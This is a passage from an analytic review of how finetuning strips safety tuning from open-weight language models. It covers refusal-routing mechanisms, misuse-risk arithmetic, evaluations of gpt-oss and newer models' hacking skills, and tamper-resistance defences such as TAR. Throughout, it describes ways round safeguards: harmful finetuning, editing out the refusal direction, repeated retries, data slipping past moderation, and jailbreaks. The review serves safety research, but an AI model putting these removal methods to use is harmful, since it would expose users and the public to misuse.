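Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their condition. Their proof supports this only when all three parts of the condition hold, and the third part, that training accelerates towards the sensitive directions, nearly assumes the result. The proof's practical importance depends on how often finetuning meets the condition. They checked that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, but they didn't measure γ for any model because it required too much computation.

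The bound also applies only early in training. If ε is the small overlap allowed at the start, the guaranteed movement is γt²/2 − εt minus further terms. This isn't positive until t exceeds 2ε/γ, and the further terms eventually become too large to ignore.

The proof also counts any change in the model's answers to safety prompts as a loss of safety, because it assumes that the original model already behaves ideally. Even a model that refused just as often, but in different words, would count as less safe. The theorem therefore guarantees that answers will change, but not that they will become more harmful.

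The paper's own experiments give mixed results. A judge rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, before and after finetuning with low-rank adapters or with all the weights:

| Finetuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
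| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all finetuning increased harmfulness, but Llama-3.2-3B was no more harmful after adapter training on the summaries or the mathematics problems. They also score how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions. This score separated most of the safer datasets from the dangerous ones when finetuning changed all the weights, but not when it used adapters. They suggest that adapters may require measuring the curvature, which would again mean estimating γ.

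Adapters trained on harmless data don't always weaken refusals, even when the data comes from a collection that often does. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 general instructions, and the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.2 to 2.4 percent. With 5,000 instructions, the rate rose to 44.8 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 7.3 to 4.5 percent with 100 instructions and rose to 9.1 percent with 5,000. The short runs may have ended before any damage appeared, but if damage can take thousands of examples to appear, many ordinary finetuning runs could also end before it does. The evidence suggests that weakened refusals are a common but not inevitable result of finetuning, and that the risk depends on the model, data and method.

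### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues propose that a finetuned model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer triggers a refusal. They describe safety tuning as a routing problem, in which the last layers direct a harmful request towards either a refusal or a compliant answer.

Guo and colleagues tested this by finetuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless instructions, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. In a version with extra safety training, the rate rose from 0 to 59.6 percent. They then looked at which tokens each layer of that version favoured. The signal for a refusal still grew through the later layers after finetuning, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher.

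Refusals were also easy to restore. After finetuning on 100 harmless instructions, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. After finetuning on 5,000, 50 examples were enough. Forcing the answer to begin with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with the most safety training, but only from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another version. Because refusals returned so quickly, finetuning probably hadn't erased the knowledge needed to recognise harm. However, ten examples might also teach a new way of refusing, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the original one survived.

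In another test, Guo and colleagues copied activations from the model before finetuning into the same place in the finetuned model. Copying the final layer's activations at the first position of the answer restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusal tokens. The final layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore the preference no matter where in the model the change began. This result is therefore not strong evidence that the final layer is responsible. Copying earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happened late in the model.

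Guo and colleagues also disagree with Springer and colleagues about curvature. Both found that refusals are sensitive mainly to changes along a few directions. Springer and colleagues describe those directions as sharply curved in the tuned model, but Guo and colleagues found that safety tuning had made them about 100 times flatter in most layers. Later finetuning made the final layer 11.2 times sharper for refusals, but only 1.2 times sharper for science questions. They argue that this renewed sharpness makes the process leading to a refusal easy to disrupt.

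The sharpness may instead result from the lost refusals. Guo and colleagues calculated it from how strongly the weights affect the log-probability of a refusal. In a model with two possible first tokens, where the refusal has probability p, the squared derivative of the refusal's log-probability with respect to its logit is (1 − p)². This is 0.0001 when p is 99 percent and about 0.56 when p is 25 percent. A model that refuses confidently will therefore look flat by this measure and become sharper as it starts to comply. This can't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, so the location of the change is still informative, but it is uncertain whether the sharpness caused the lost refusals or resulted from them.

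The finetuning in these experiments was also fairly intense. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after 100 examples and to 28.0 percent, close to guessing, after 5,000. Refusals declined more than knowledge did, but the damage extended well beyond refusals. These settings may also explain why random harmless examples did so much damage here, when 100 random examples barely affected Llama-2 in Guan and colleagues' experiments. Even finetuning on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety led to harmful answers more than half the time.

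### Whether safety occupies its own part of the weights

If safety depended on its own set of directions in weight space, a developer could block finetuning from changing those directions while letting it change the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its tuned version and found the main directions of the difference. They did the same for versions they had trained only on safe answers.

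They then finetuned the models on mathematics or on harmful examples and kept only the part of each update along the main directions of safety tuning. This part made the models better at mathematics or more harmful, depending on the data, and had a larger effect than a random part of the same size. Any training therefore seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

Next, they finetuned on a mixture with 20 percent harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the same directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. This reduced ability more than removing random directions did, without reducing harmfulness any faster. They also found that updates from harmful training were never most similar to those from safety training, although one would expect them to be if both acted on the same special set of weights.

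This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Arditi and colleagues or of Wei and colleagues, because the experiments tested different claims. Removing one part of a model can stop refusals even if that part also has other uses and training can stop refusals in other ways. The freezing experiment is consistent with this. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are good evidence against defences that block a fixed set of directions taken from the weight difference, but they don't rule out a smaller or nonlinear mechanism, or one that the main directions of the weight difference don't capture.

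### Which explanations fit together

Shallow tuning, the refusal direction and safety routing can all describe the same process. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in the template tokens between the request and the answer. Later layers can turn it into a high score for a refusal token, and the first few tokens then steer the rest of the answer. Weakening any of these steps would raise the compliance rate. The safety basin is also consistent with this account, since random changes to the weights would mostly miss such a small mechanism.

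It is less clear whether finetuning weakens the existing mechanism, as safety routing suggests, or builds a way around it, as Wei and colleagues suspect. A researcher could test this by restoring the refusal direction to its original strength in a finetuned model's earlier layers and leaving the finetuned later layers unchanged. If the model refused again, the later part of the mechanism would still work, and the damage would be earlier. If it kept complying, finetuning would have broken or bypassed the later part. Repeating the test at different layers would show where the refusal signal is lost.

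Under the alignment instability condition, curvature causes the weights to drift along the sensitive directions. A simpler possibility is that harmless data pushes them along those directions from the first step. Early in training, doubling the number of steps should double the movement if the push is direct, and quadruple it if curvature is the cause. With harmful examples, the gradients on the opening tokens are large from the start, which suggests a direct push. For harmless data, researchers would need to record the movement at each step to tell which explanation is right.

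Elasticity is the hardest explanation to reconcile with the others, because it implies that a finetuned model's behavior depends mainly on its pretraining data. Developers can already change how often a base model gives harmful answers by editing its pretraining text. A researcher could take two base models that differ in this way, tune both until they refused equally often, and then finetune both on the same harmless data until their compliance rates levelled off. If elasticity is the main cause, each model should return to roughly the compliance rate it had before safety tuning. The two models should instead have similar rates if the finetuning data and the refusal mechanism matter more.

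## From a change in probability to a change in misuse risk

If finetuning makes a model 100 times as likely to give harmful help, the risk of misuse doesn't necessarily rise 100-fold. The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, whether they keep trying after a refusal, whether the answers are good enough to act on, and what those people could have found elsewhere.

### The risk calculation

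For one kind of harmful request, the expected number of answers that make a real difference is

N × p × u × a

where N is the number of malicious attempts, p is their average query risk, u is the share of harmful answers that are good enough to use, and a is the share of usable answers that the person couldn't have got from another source.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people make 100,000 malicious attempts, p is 0.1 percent, u is 20 percent and a is 10 percent. The model gives 100 harmful answers. Of these, 20 are usable, and 2 add something to what the person could have found anyway. If finetuning raises p to 50 percent and changes nothing else, 1,000 answers add something.

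Finetuning often changes more than the probability of harmful help. It can damage the model, which lowers u, and a reputation for compliance may attract more malicious users, which raises N. Comparing different kinds of harm also requires weighting them by severity, since a thousand scam emails and one attack on a hospital are hard to count in the same unit.

What a model adds also shrinks as other models catch up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that each group of people finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so if the model is worth q to that group, releasing its weights adds

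q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who then wait about a year on average, and at 0.70 for people defending computer systems. After one year, the release adds 39 percent of q for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. For opportunistic misusers, who have few other ways to get such a model, λ is near zero and the release adds almost all of q. These rates are assumed, not measured, but they show why a single figure for a can be misleading, since the same release may add much more for a teenager than for a foreign intelligence agency.

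### Repeated attempts

The formula behind attack success rates also applies to one person who keeps trying. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent if the query risk is 1 in a million and 63 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. For a small query risk p, an even chance of success takes about 0.69/p attempts, or roughly 690,000 at the lower risk and 6,900 at the higher one. A program can send 6,900 requests in an afternoon, so a risk that seems negligible for one request may offer little protection against someone who automates the attempts.

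The query risk in the formula must be that of the prompt the person repeats, and an average over many prompts can give the wrong answer. Suppose 1 wording in 100 has a risk of 1 in 100 and the others have none, so the average is 1 in 10,000. Someone who picks a wording at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only a 1 percent chance of success, because 99 percent of wordings never work. Trying 10,000 different wordings once each would give them a 63 percent chance.

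The person must also recognise a good answer. This is easy for code, which they can run, but much harder for a laboratory procedure, where testing one answer may take weeks and special equipment. Thousands of attempts are therefore more useful to a hacker than to an untrained person who wants to make a weapon.

### The same shift at different starting points

The effect of a hundredfold rise in the odds, or about 4.6 in log-odds, on the number of harmful answers depends heavily on where the model starts. These figures are illustrations:

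| Query risk before | Query risk after | Extra harmful answers per million attempts | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 99 | 1% → 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | About 9,800 | 63% → almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | About 817,000 | Almost 100% → almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | About 490,000 | Almost 100% → almost 100% |

If each malicious user asks only once, the shift increases misuse most for a model that already helps fairly often. When training multiplies the odds of harmful help by k, the probability rises most from a starting point of 1/(1 + √k). For k = 100, this largest rise is from 1/11, or about 9 percent, to about 91 percent.

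For a user willing to make 10,000 attempts, the order is reversed. The model that starts at 0.1 was already almost certain to help eventually, so finetuning only saves the user time. The model that starts at 1 in a million would probably not have helped in any of the 10,000 attempts, and the same shift removes most of that protection.

Training on a handful of harmful examples has typically added about 6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 400. If that shift also applied to a request with a query risk of 1 in a million, the risk would rise to about 1 in 2,500. But the finetuning experiments measured average rates over many requests, so the rarest outcomes may not shift by the same amount.

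### When people finetune only some copies

Releasing a model's weights leads to many copies, and most people who download one don't remove its safeguards. A small share of finetuned copies can still dominate the total. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of copies help with half of all harmful requests after finetuning, and that the other 99 percent still help with 1 in 10,000. If every copy receives the same number of malicious requests, the average rate is

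0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.005 + 0.000099 ≈ 0.0051

The finetuned copies give 0.005/0.0051, or about 98 percent, of the harmful answers. If the developer halved the rate of the untouched copies through better safety tuning, the total would fall by only about 1 percent. Halving the number of finetuned copies would cut it by 49 percent. The finetuned copies would still give half of all harmful answers if they made up only 1 copy in 5,000.

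The result depends heavily on how safe the original model is. If the original copies helped with 20 percent of harmful requests instead of 0.01 percent, the finetuned ones would give only about 2.5 percent of the harmful answers. The higher rate may be closer to the truth for some open-weight models, since the four that Dai and Patel tested failed to refuse between 10 and 34 percent of harmful requests.

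Malicious users don't choose copies at random, either. If, in the first example, they sent 30 percent of their requests to finetuned copies, those copies would give more than 99.9 percent of the harmful answers.

People who want a model without safeguards have many to choose from. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly from other people. It also found 1,643 applications that use such models, and classified 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious. The rest, including many general chatbots, could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. These are counts of files and programs, not of users or requests, so they can't be used to replace the invented 1 percent.

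### Capability after safeguards come off

A high compliance rate is dangerous only if the model knows something worth asking for. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two by multiplying a capability score by a compliance rate:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much this product changes when a model's safeguards are removed. If a model answers 70 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and removing its safeguards raises its compliance rate from 5 to 90 percent, the product rises from 0.035 to 0.63, a gap of about 0.6.

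To measure accuracy, the toolkit uses a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless but require knowledge related to dangerous work. The program reads the probabilities the model gives to the four options, so it can score a model that would otherwise refuse. To measure compliance, the toolkit uses a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous questions and StrongREJECT's grader.

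Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by finetuning on 51 harmful examples or by editing out the refusal direction. The largest Llama model didn't fit on their hardware, so they finetuned a compressed version separately and skipped the edit. In the biology tests, the original Llama models generally complied with under 5 percent of requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest.

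The safety gap therefore widened with size in both families. The original models scored about the same at every size, because their refusals hid the larger models' greater knowledge. A developer who tested only these models would have seen no sign that the larger ones were more dangerous without safeguards.

The product can be misleading as a measure of risk. Random guessing gets 25 percent on a test with four options, so a model that knew nothing and always complied would score 0.25. If scores are rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1, the difference between the Llama models grows, with the smallest at 0.4 and the largest at 0.8. The gap between scores with and without safeguards can also mislead. Llama-3.3-70B complied fairly often before anyone removed its safeguards, which makes its gap narrower but doesn't make it safer. The score without safeguards is a better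 guide than the gap to what an attacker could get.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also fail to show that a model's answers have become worse. The finetuned Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on quality, though the loss was smaller for larger models. Editing out the refusal direction caused almost no loss in quality.

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared what models can do after each kind of removal. The study covered six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It finetuned each one on data with a small share of harmful examples, and separately edited out the refusal direction. Three of the models show how differently this can turn out:

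| Model | Version | Refused harmful requests | Helped with cyberattack requests | Loss on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 99.4% | 67.7% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Finetuned | 24.6% | 97.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 38.7% | 98.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 98.4% | 98.1% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finetuned | 24.9% | 97.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Edited | 9.9% | 98.6% | 0.0% |
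| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Original | 81.2% | 80.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Finetuned | 34.8% | 60.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Edited | 70.6% | 81.9% | 5.4% |

The original Llama model refused almost every request in the general test but helped with almost every request in the cyberattack test, so removing its safeguards made practically no difference to its cyberattack results. Finetuning the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B cut its refusals in the general test by more than half, which means p rose for those requests. But the finetuned model helped with fewer cyberattack requests than before, so p × u fell for them.

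Across all six models, finetuning lowered scores on ordinary tests by 13.4 percent on average, compared with 2.2 percent for the edit. Finetuning also increased the share of summaries with factual errors by 41 percentage points, while the edit slightly reduced it. Someone using one of the finetuned models would get more answers but also more false ones. Halloran used only one finetuning recipe, and a more careful one might do less damage.

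### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has shown that careful training can do less damage. Before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers finetuned the model to be as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker as a skilled team with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, which could do a lot of further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

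They first trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining the model's scores on general tests. They then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

In biology, the results depended on whether refusals had been holding down the model's score. The released model scored zero on a test of long answers about biological threats because it refused the questions, while the finetuned model beat the estimated expert score of about 20 percent. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the finetuned model still scored below the experts, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three.

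The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so further training had no refusals to remove. The training improved performance slightly at most, within the margin of error. Neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute many failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

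They also estimated how far persistence could make up for limited skill. Getting a 75 percent success rate on professional-level hacking challenges would take about 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching publicly available code for flaws on their own computers, but on a live system, hundreds of failed attacks would probably alert the defenders.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the finetuned model didn't reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in either area. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss, so the release seemed to add little.

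Wallace and colleagues didn't finetune the models they compared with gpt-oss. Those models could probably have done better with finetuning, so gpt-oss may have added even less than it seemed to. But the worst case for gpt-oss could be worse than the one they measured, because they used little training data and simple tools, and a real attacker could add back biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

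Measuring only what a release adds can also miss a gradual build-up. If each of ten successive releases were 5 percent more capable than the best open-weight model before it, none would seem to change much, but the last would be 63 percent more capable than the best model available before the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

### Newer open-weight models

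Open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the two models performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

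Later the same month, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three harder networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

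Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, so AISI didn't need to modify it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. For tasks like these, p is close to 1 in the model as released, so finetuning to remove refusals would barely raise it. The risk depends on how capable the model is and who uses it.

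How often GLM-5.2 refuses depends heavily on the kind of request. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of 10 tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the model refused no requests, even for biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a bad purpose, which a malicious user can leave out.

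GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models CAISI tested. CAISI did not remove the safeguards built into the weights, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A worst-case estimate would require malicious finetuning, which Wallace and colleagues used and which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends for open-weight models. In biology, where refusals still block some requests, testing only the released version could miss much of the risk.

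### Does safety tuning matter once weights are public?

Some of this evidence suggests that safety tuning does little for open-weight models. The argument goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. Removing them leaves the dangerous capability in place.
3. The people most likely to cause serious harm will remove the refusals, or download a copy from someone who already has.
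4. The developer can't monitor the copies or take them back.
5. So safety tuning barely reduces the serious harm that an open-weight model causes.

The claim about cost is well supported. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Removal also used to require some technical knowledge, but a tool released in late 2025 does it with a single command. 10a Labs found that the number of new models without safeguards then rose from about 89 to 338 a month. People who download one of these models don't need to use the tool themselves.

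The capability mostly survives, though clumsy removal can cause a substantial loss, as in Halloran's finetuned models. Developers could in principle delete the dangerous knowledge itself, which would leave an attacker with less to recover. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for doing this after training, using harmless facts and skills as stand-ins. No method both withstood attempts at recovery and left the model's other skills intact.

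*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers lose control of released copies of a model. But they can delay the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

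The argument's weakest assumption is about who causes the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. The benefit of safety tuning depends on how much of the harm each group causes.

Suppose that casual users make 1,000 malicious attempts and determined attackers make 10. Without safety tuning, the model helps with half of all attempts. Safety tuning cuts the rate for casual users to 1 in 1,000 but doesn't change the rate for attackers, because they remove it. The number of harmful answers falls from 505 to 6. If every harmful answer does equal damage, safety tuning prevents 99 percent of the harm. If an attacker's success does 1,000 times as much damage as a casual user's, safety tuning prevents only 9 percent. In this invented example, two people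 could agree on all the evidence about finetuning but disagree about whether safety tuning is worthwhile, because they disagree about how much damage attackers do.

Commey makes the same distinction in a model of release decisions. Safeguards deter a share δ of opportunistic misuse m, leaving (1 − δ) × m, but sophisticated attackers get the full benefit of the language model either way. Safeguards also cause needless refusals, which reduce the language model's value to defenders by a share f. Safeguards mostly deter opportunistic users, who gain the most from a release because they have few alternatives. This is a good reason to keep safety tuning even if skilled attackers always remove it.

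A malicious user doesn't have to finetune a model if thousands of altered ones are available for download, so the fact that most people don't finetune limits misuse less than it seems to. The deterrent effect depends on how many malicious users know about the altered models and bother to look for them. Many of these models are small enough to run on a laptop, and someone who settles for one gets less capable help than the best open-weight models could give.

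Safety tuning also protects people who don't intend any harm. Someone in distress may ask an impulsive question about hurting themselves, or a company's customer-service bot may receive a request its owner never expected. These people have no reason to look for a model without safeguards, so safety tuning can protect them even if refusals are easy to remove. But the protection can be lost by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a company may weaken its model's refusals while finetuning on harmless data, then publish the model or build it into a product, where malicious users can exploit the mistake.

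The argument therefore holds for determined attackers if the model has the capability they want, but it does not hold for all the harm an open-weight model could cause.

### What a hosted service can limit

A company that keeps its weights private has ways to limit misuse besides safety tuning. It can limit retries, close accounts and add new filters when someone finds a jailbreak.

Suppose a provider detects each malicious attempt with probability d and closes the account after the first detection. On each attempt, the user gets harmful help with probability p. If that fails, they can try again with probability 1 − d. The chance that they ever succeed with that account is

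p / (p + d − p × d)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 10 percent, the user's chance of succeeding before being detected is about 1 in 1,000, however many attempts they had planned. Without detection, 10,000 attempts would give them a 63 percent chance. Even a detector that catches 1 attempt in 100 would keep the chance to about 1 percent. The user can open new accounts, so the provider also has to make that difficult.

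These limits work only if the model usually refuses. If finetuning has raised p to 50 percent, the user has a 91 percent chance of succeeding before a detector with d at 10 percent stops them. For a hosted model, screening finetuning jobs can therefore matter more than limiting retries. The provider can inspect the training data, test the finished model and refuse to run it.

Screening sometimes fails. Halloran cites an experiment in which training data with 2 percent harmful examples got past OpenAI's moderation and reduced GPT-4o's refusals on standard tests by as much as 95.8 percent. Hosted models can also be misused without finetuning. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that work on many kinds of request. But a provider that discovers these problems can fix a jailbreak for every user at once or shut down a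 harmful finetuned model.

A malicious user who gives up on a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one, so the hosted model's protections prevent little harm overall when an open-weight model can answer the request equally well. The protections matter most for capabilities that only hosted models have. For hacking, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models catch up with hosted ones within four to seven months.

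## How long safety training lasts and how to make it last

The durability of a safeguard is the amount of further training it withstands before the rate of harmful help passes a set level. If R(t) is the rate after t steps of finetuning and c is the limit, then

durability = the smallest t for which R(t) ≥ c

How long safety tuning lasts depends on the limit chosen for the rate of harmful answers. In the experiment where 100 harmful examples undid the safety tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, that rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps and 76.4 percent after four. The safety tuning therefore lasted one or two steps with a limit of 20 percent, and three or four with a limit of 50 percent.

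Researchers also measure durability in training examples or in money, partly because a step can use anywhere from a few examples to thousands. A run of 10,000 steps with 16 examples each has ten times as many steps as a run of 1,000 steps with 64 examples each, but it uses only 2.5 times as many examples (160,000 versus 64,000).

### Why a durability claim needs a budget

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluating safeguards to certifying safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover a burglar with more time or better tools. A claim that a model's safeguards are durable should likewise specify how much training the attacker can do, on what data, by which methods and in how many attempts.

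Suppose an evaluator sets the limit for the rate of harmful help at 20 percent and finetunes a model with three different settings. The rate passes the limit after 5,000 steps with the first setting, 900 with the second and 40 with the third. The average is 1,980 steps, but an attacker who tries all three settings will find the one that takes 40. An evaluator who had tried only the first setting would have overestimated the model's durability more than a hundredfold. Durability for a given budget is therefore the smallest number of steps needed to pass the limit with any setting an attacker could try within that budget.

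Attackers can also repeat finetuning with the same settings, because the random order of the training examples changes the outcome. If one run in five removes the safeguard, ten runs have an 89 percent chance of removing it at least once. The attacker can test each finished model and keep the most harmful one, so the worst run is more informative than the average.

### Removing willingness or removing knowledge

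Ordinary safety tuning makes a model less willing to help with harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in the weights. In the earlier risk calculation, this lowers p, the probability of harmful help. Other safeguards try to remove dangerous knowledge or keep the model from acquiring it, which would lower u, the share of harmful answers that are good enough to use.

Finetuning on ten examples can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, because the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. Ten examples are too few to add missing knowledge, such as a branch of biology. An attacker would have to find texts that contain it and train the model on many of them, so safeguards that actually remove knowledge should last longer than refusal training.

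However, knowledge can seem to be gone when it is only hidden. To test for this, Qi and colleagues suggest finetuning the model on data unrelated to the removed subject. If the model can then answer questions about that subject, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the new data couldn't have supplied it.

### Deeper refusal training

One way to strengthen willingness-based safeguards is to train refusals beyond the first few words of an answer. The developer takes a harmful request x and a harmful answer, cuts the answer off after k tokens, and attaches a refusal. Training then minimises

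−log p(refusal | x, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

for many different values of k, along with the usual loss on ordinary data. The model learns to stop and refuse even after it has begun to comply.

This training made a version of Llama-2 continue harmful openings only 2.8 percent of the time. It works well against people who can write the start of the model's answer but can't change its weights. Harmful finetuning still undid it. That is unsurprising, because the harmful knowledge was still in the model and an attacker can train on complete harmful answers that never turn into refusals.

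### Training against simulated tampering

Another approach is to attack the model during its own safety training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles the model's internal activations on texts about a dangerous subject. It then repeats the following steps:

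1. Finetune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Change the original model's weights in a direction that should make the same attack less successful.
4. Train on ordinary text at the same time, so that the model stays useful.

In symbols, with θ for the original weights, the method minimises

λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_ordinary(θ)

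where the average is over the simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. Working out exactly how a change in θ affects the result of 64 further steps would take too much computation. The method instead treats each attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights, so it can apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

The choice of safety loss mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacked copy's prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to spread its probability as evenly as possible across possible next tokens, which eventually hindered the simulated attacks from start to finish.

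They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about three dangerous subjects. The questions are harmless but require related expertise, and guessing gets 25 percent. Up to 26 kinds of finetuning attack, mostly 500 steps long, then tried to restore the knowledge:

| Subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, average after attacks | Other subjects, before and after TAR |
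|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The best competing defence in biology ended at 61.3 percent after the attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance. But it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, which is a large loss for a developer to accept when its rivals don't use TAR.

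TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five finetuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model, which is about a third lower odds. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### How small changes broke the defences

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues examined this claim using the released biology model. They also examined RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, had reported that a model with this defence still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after finetuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

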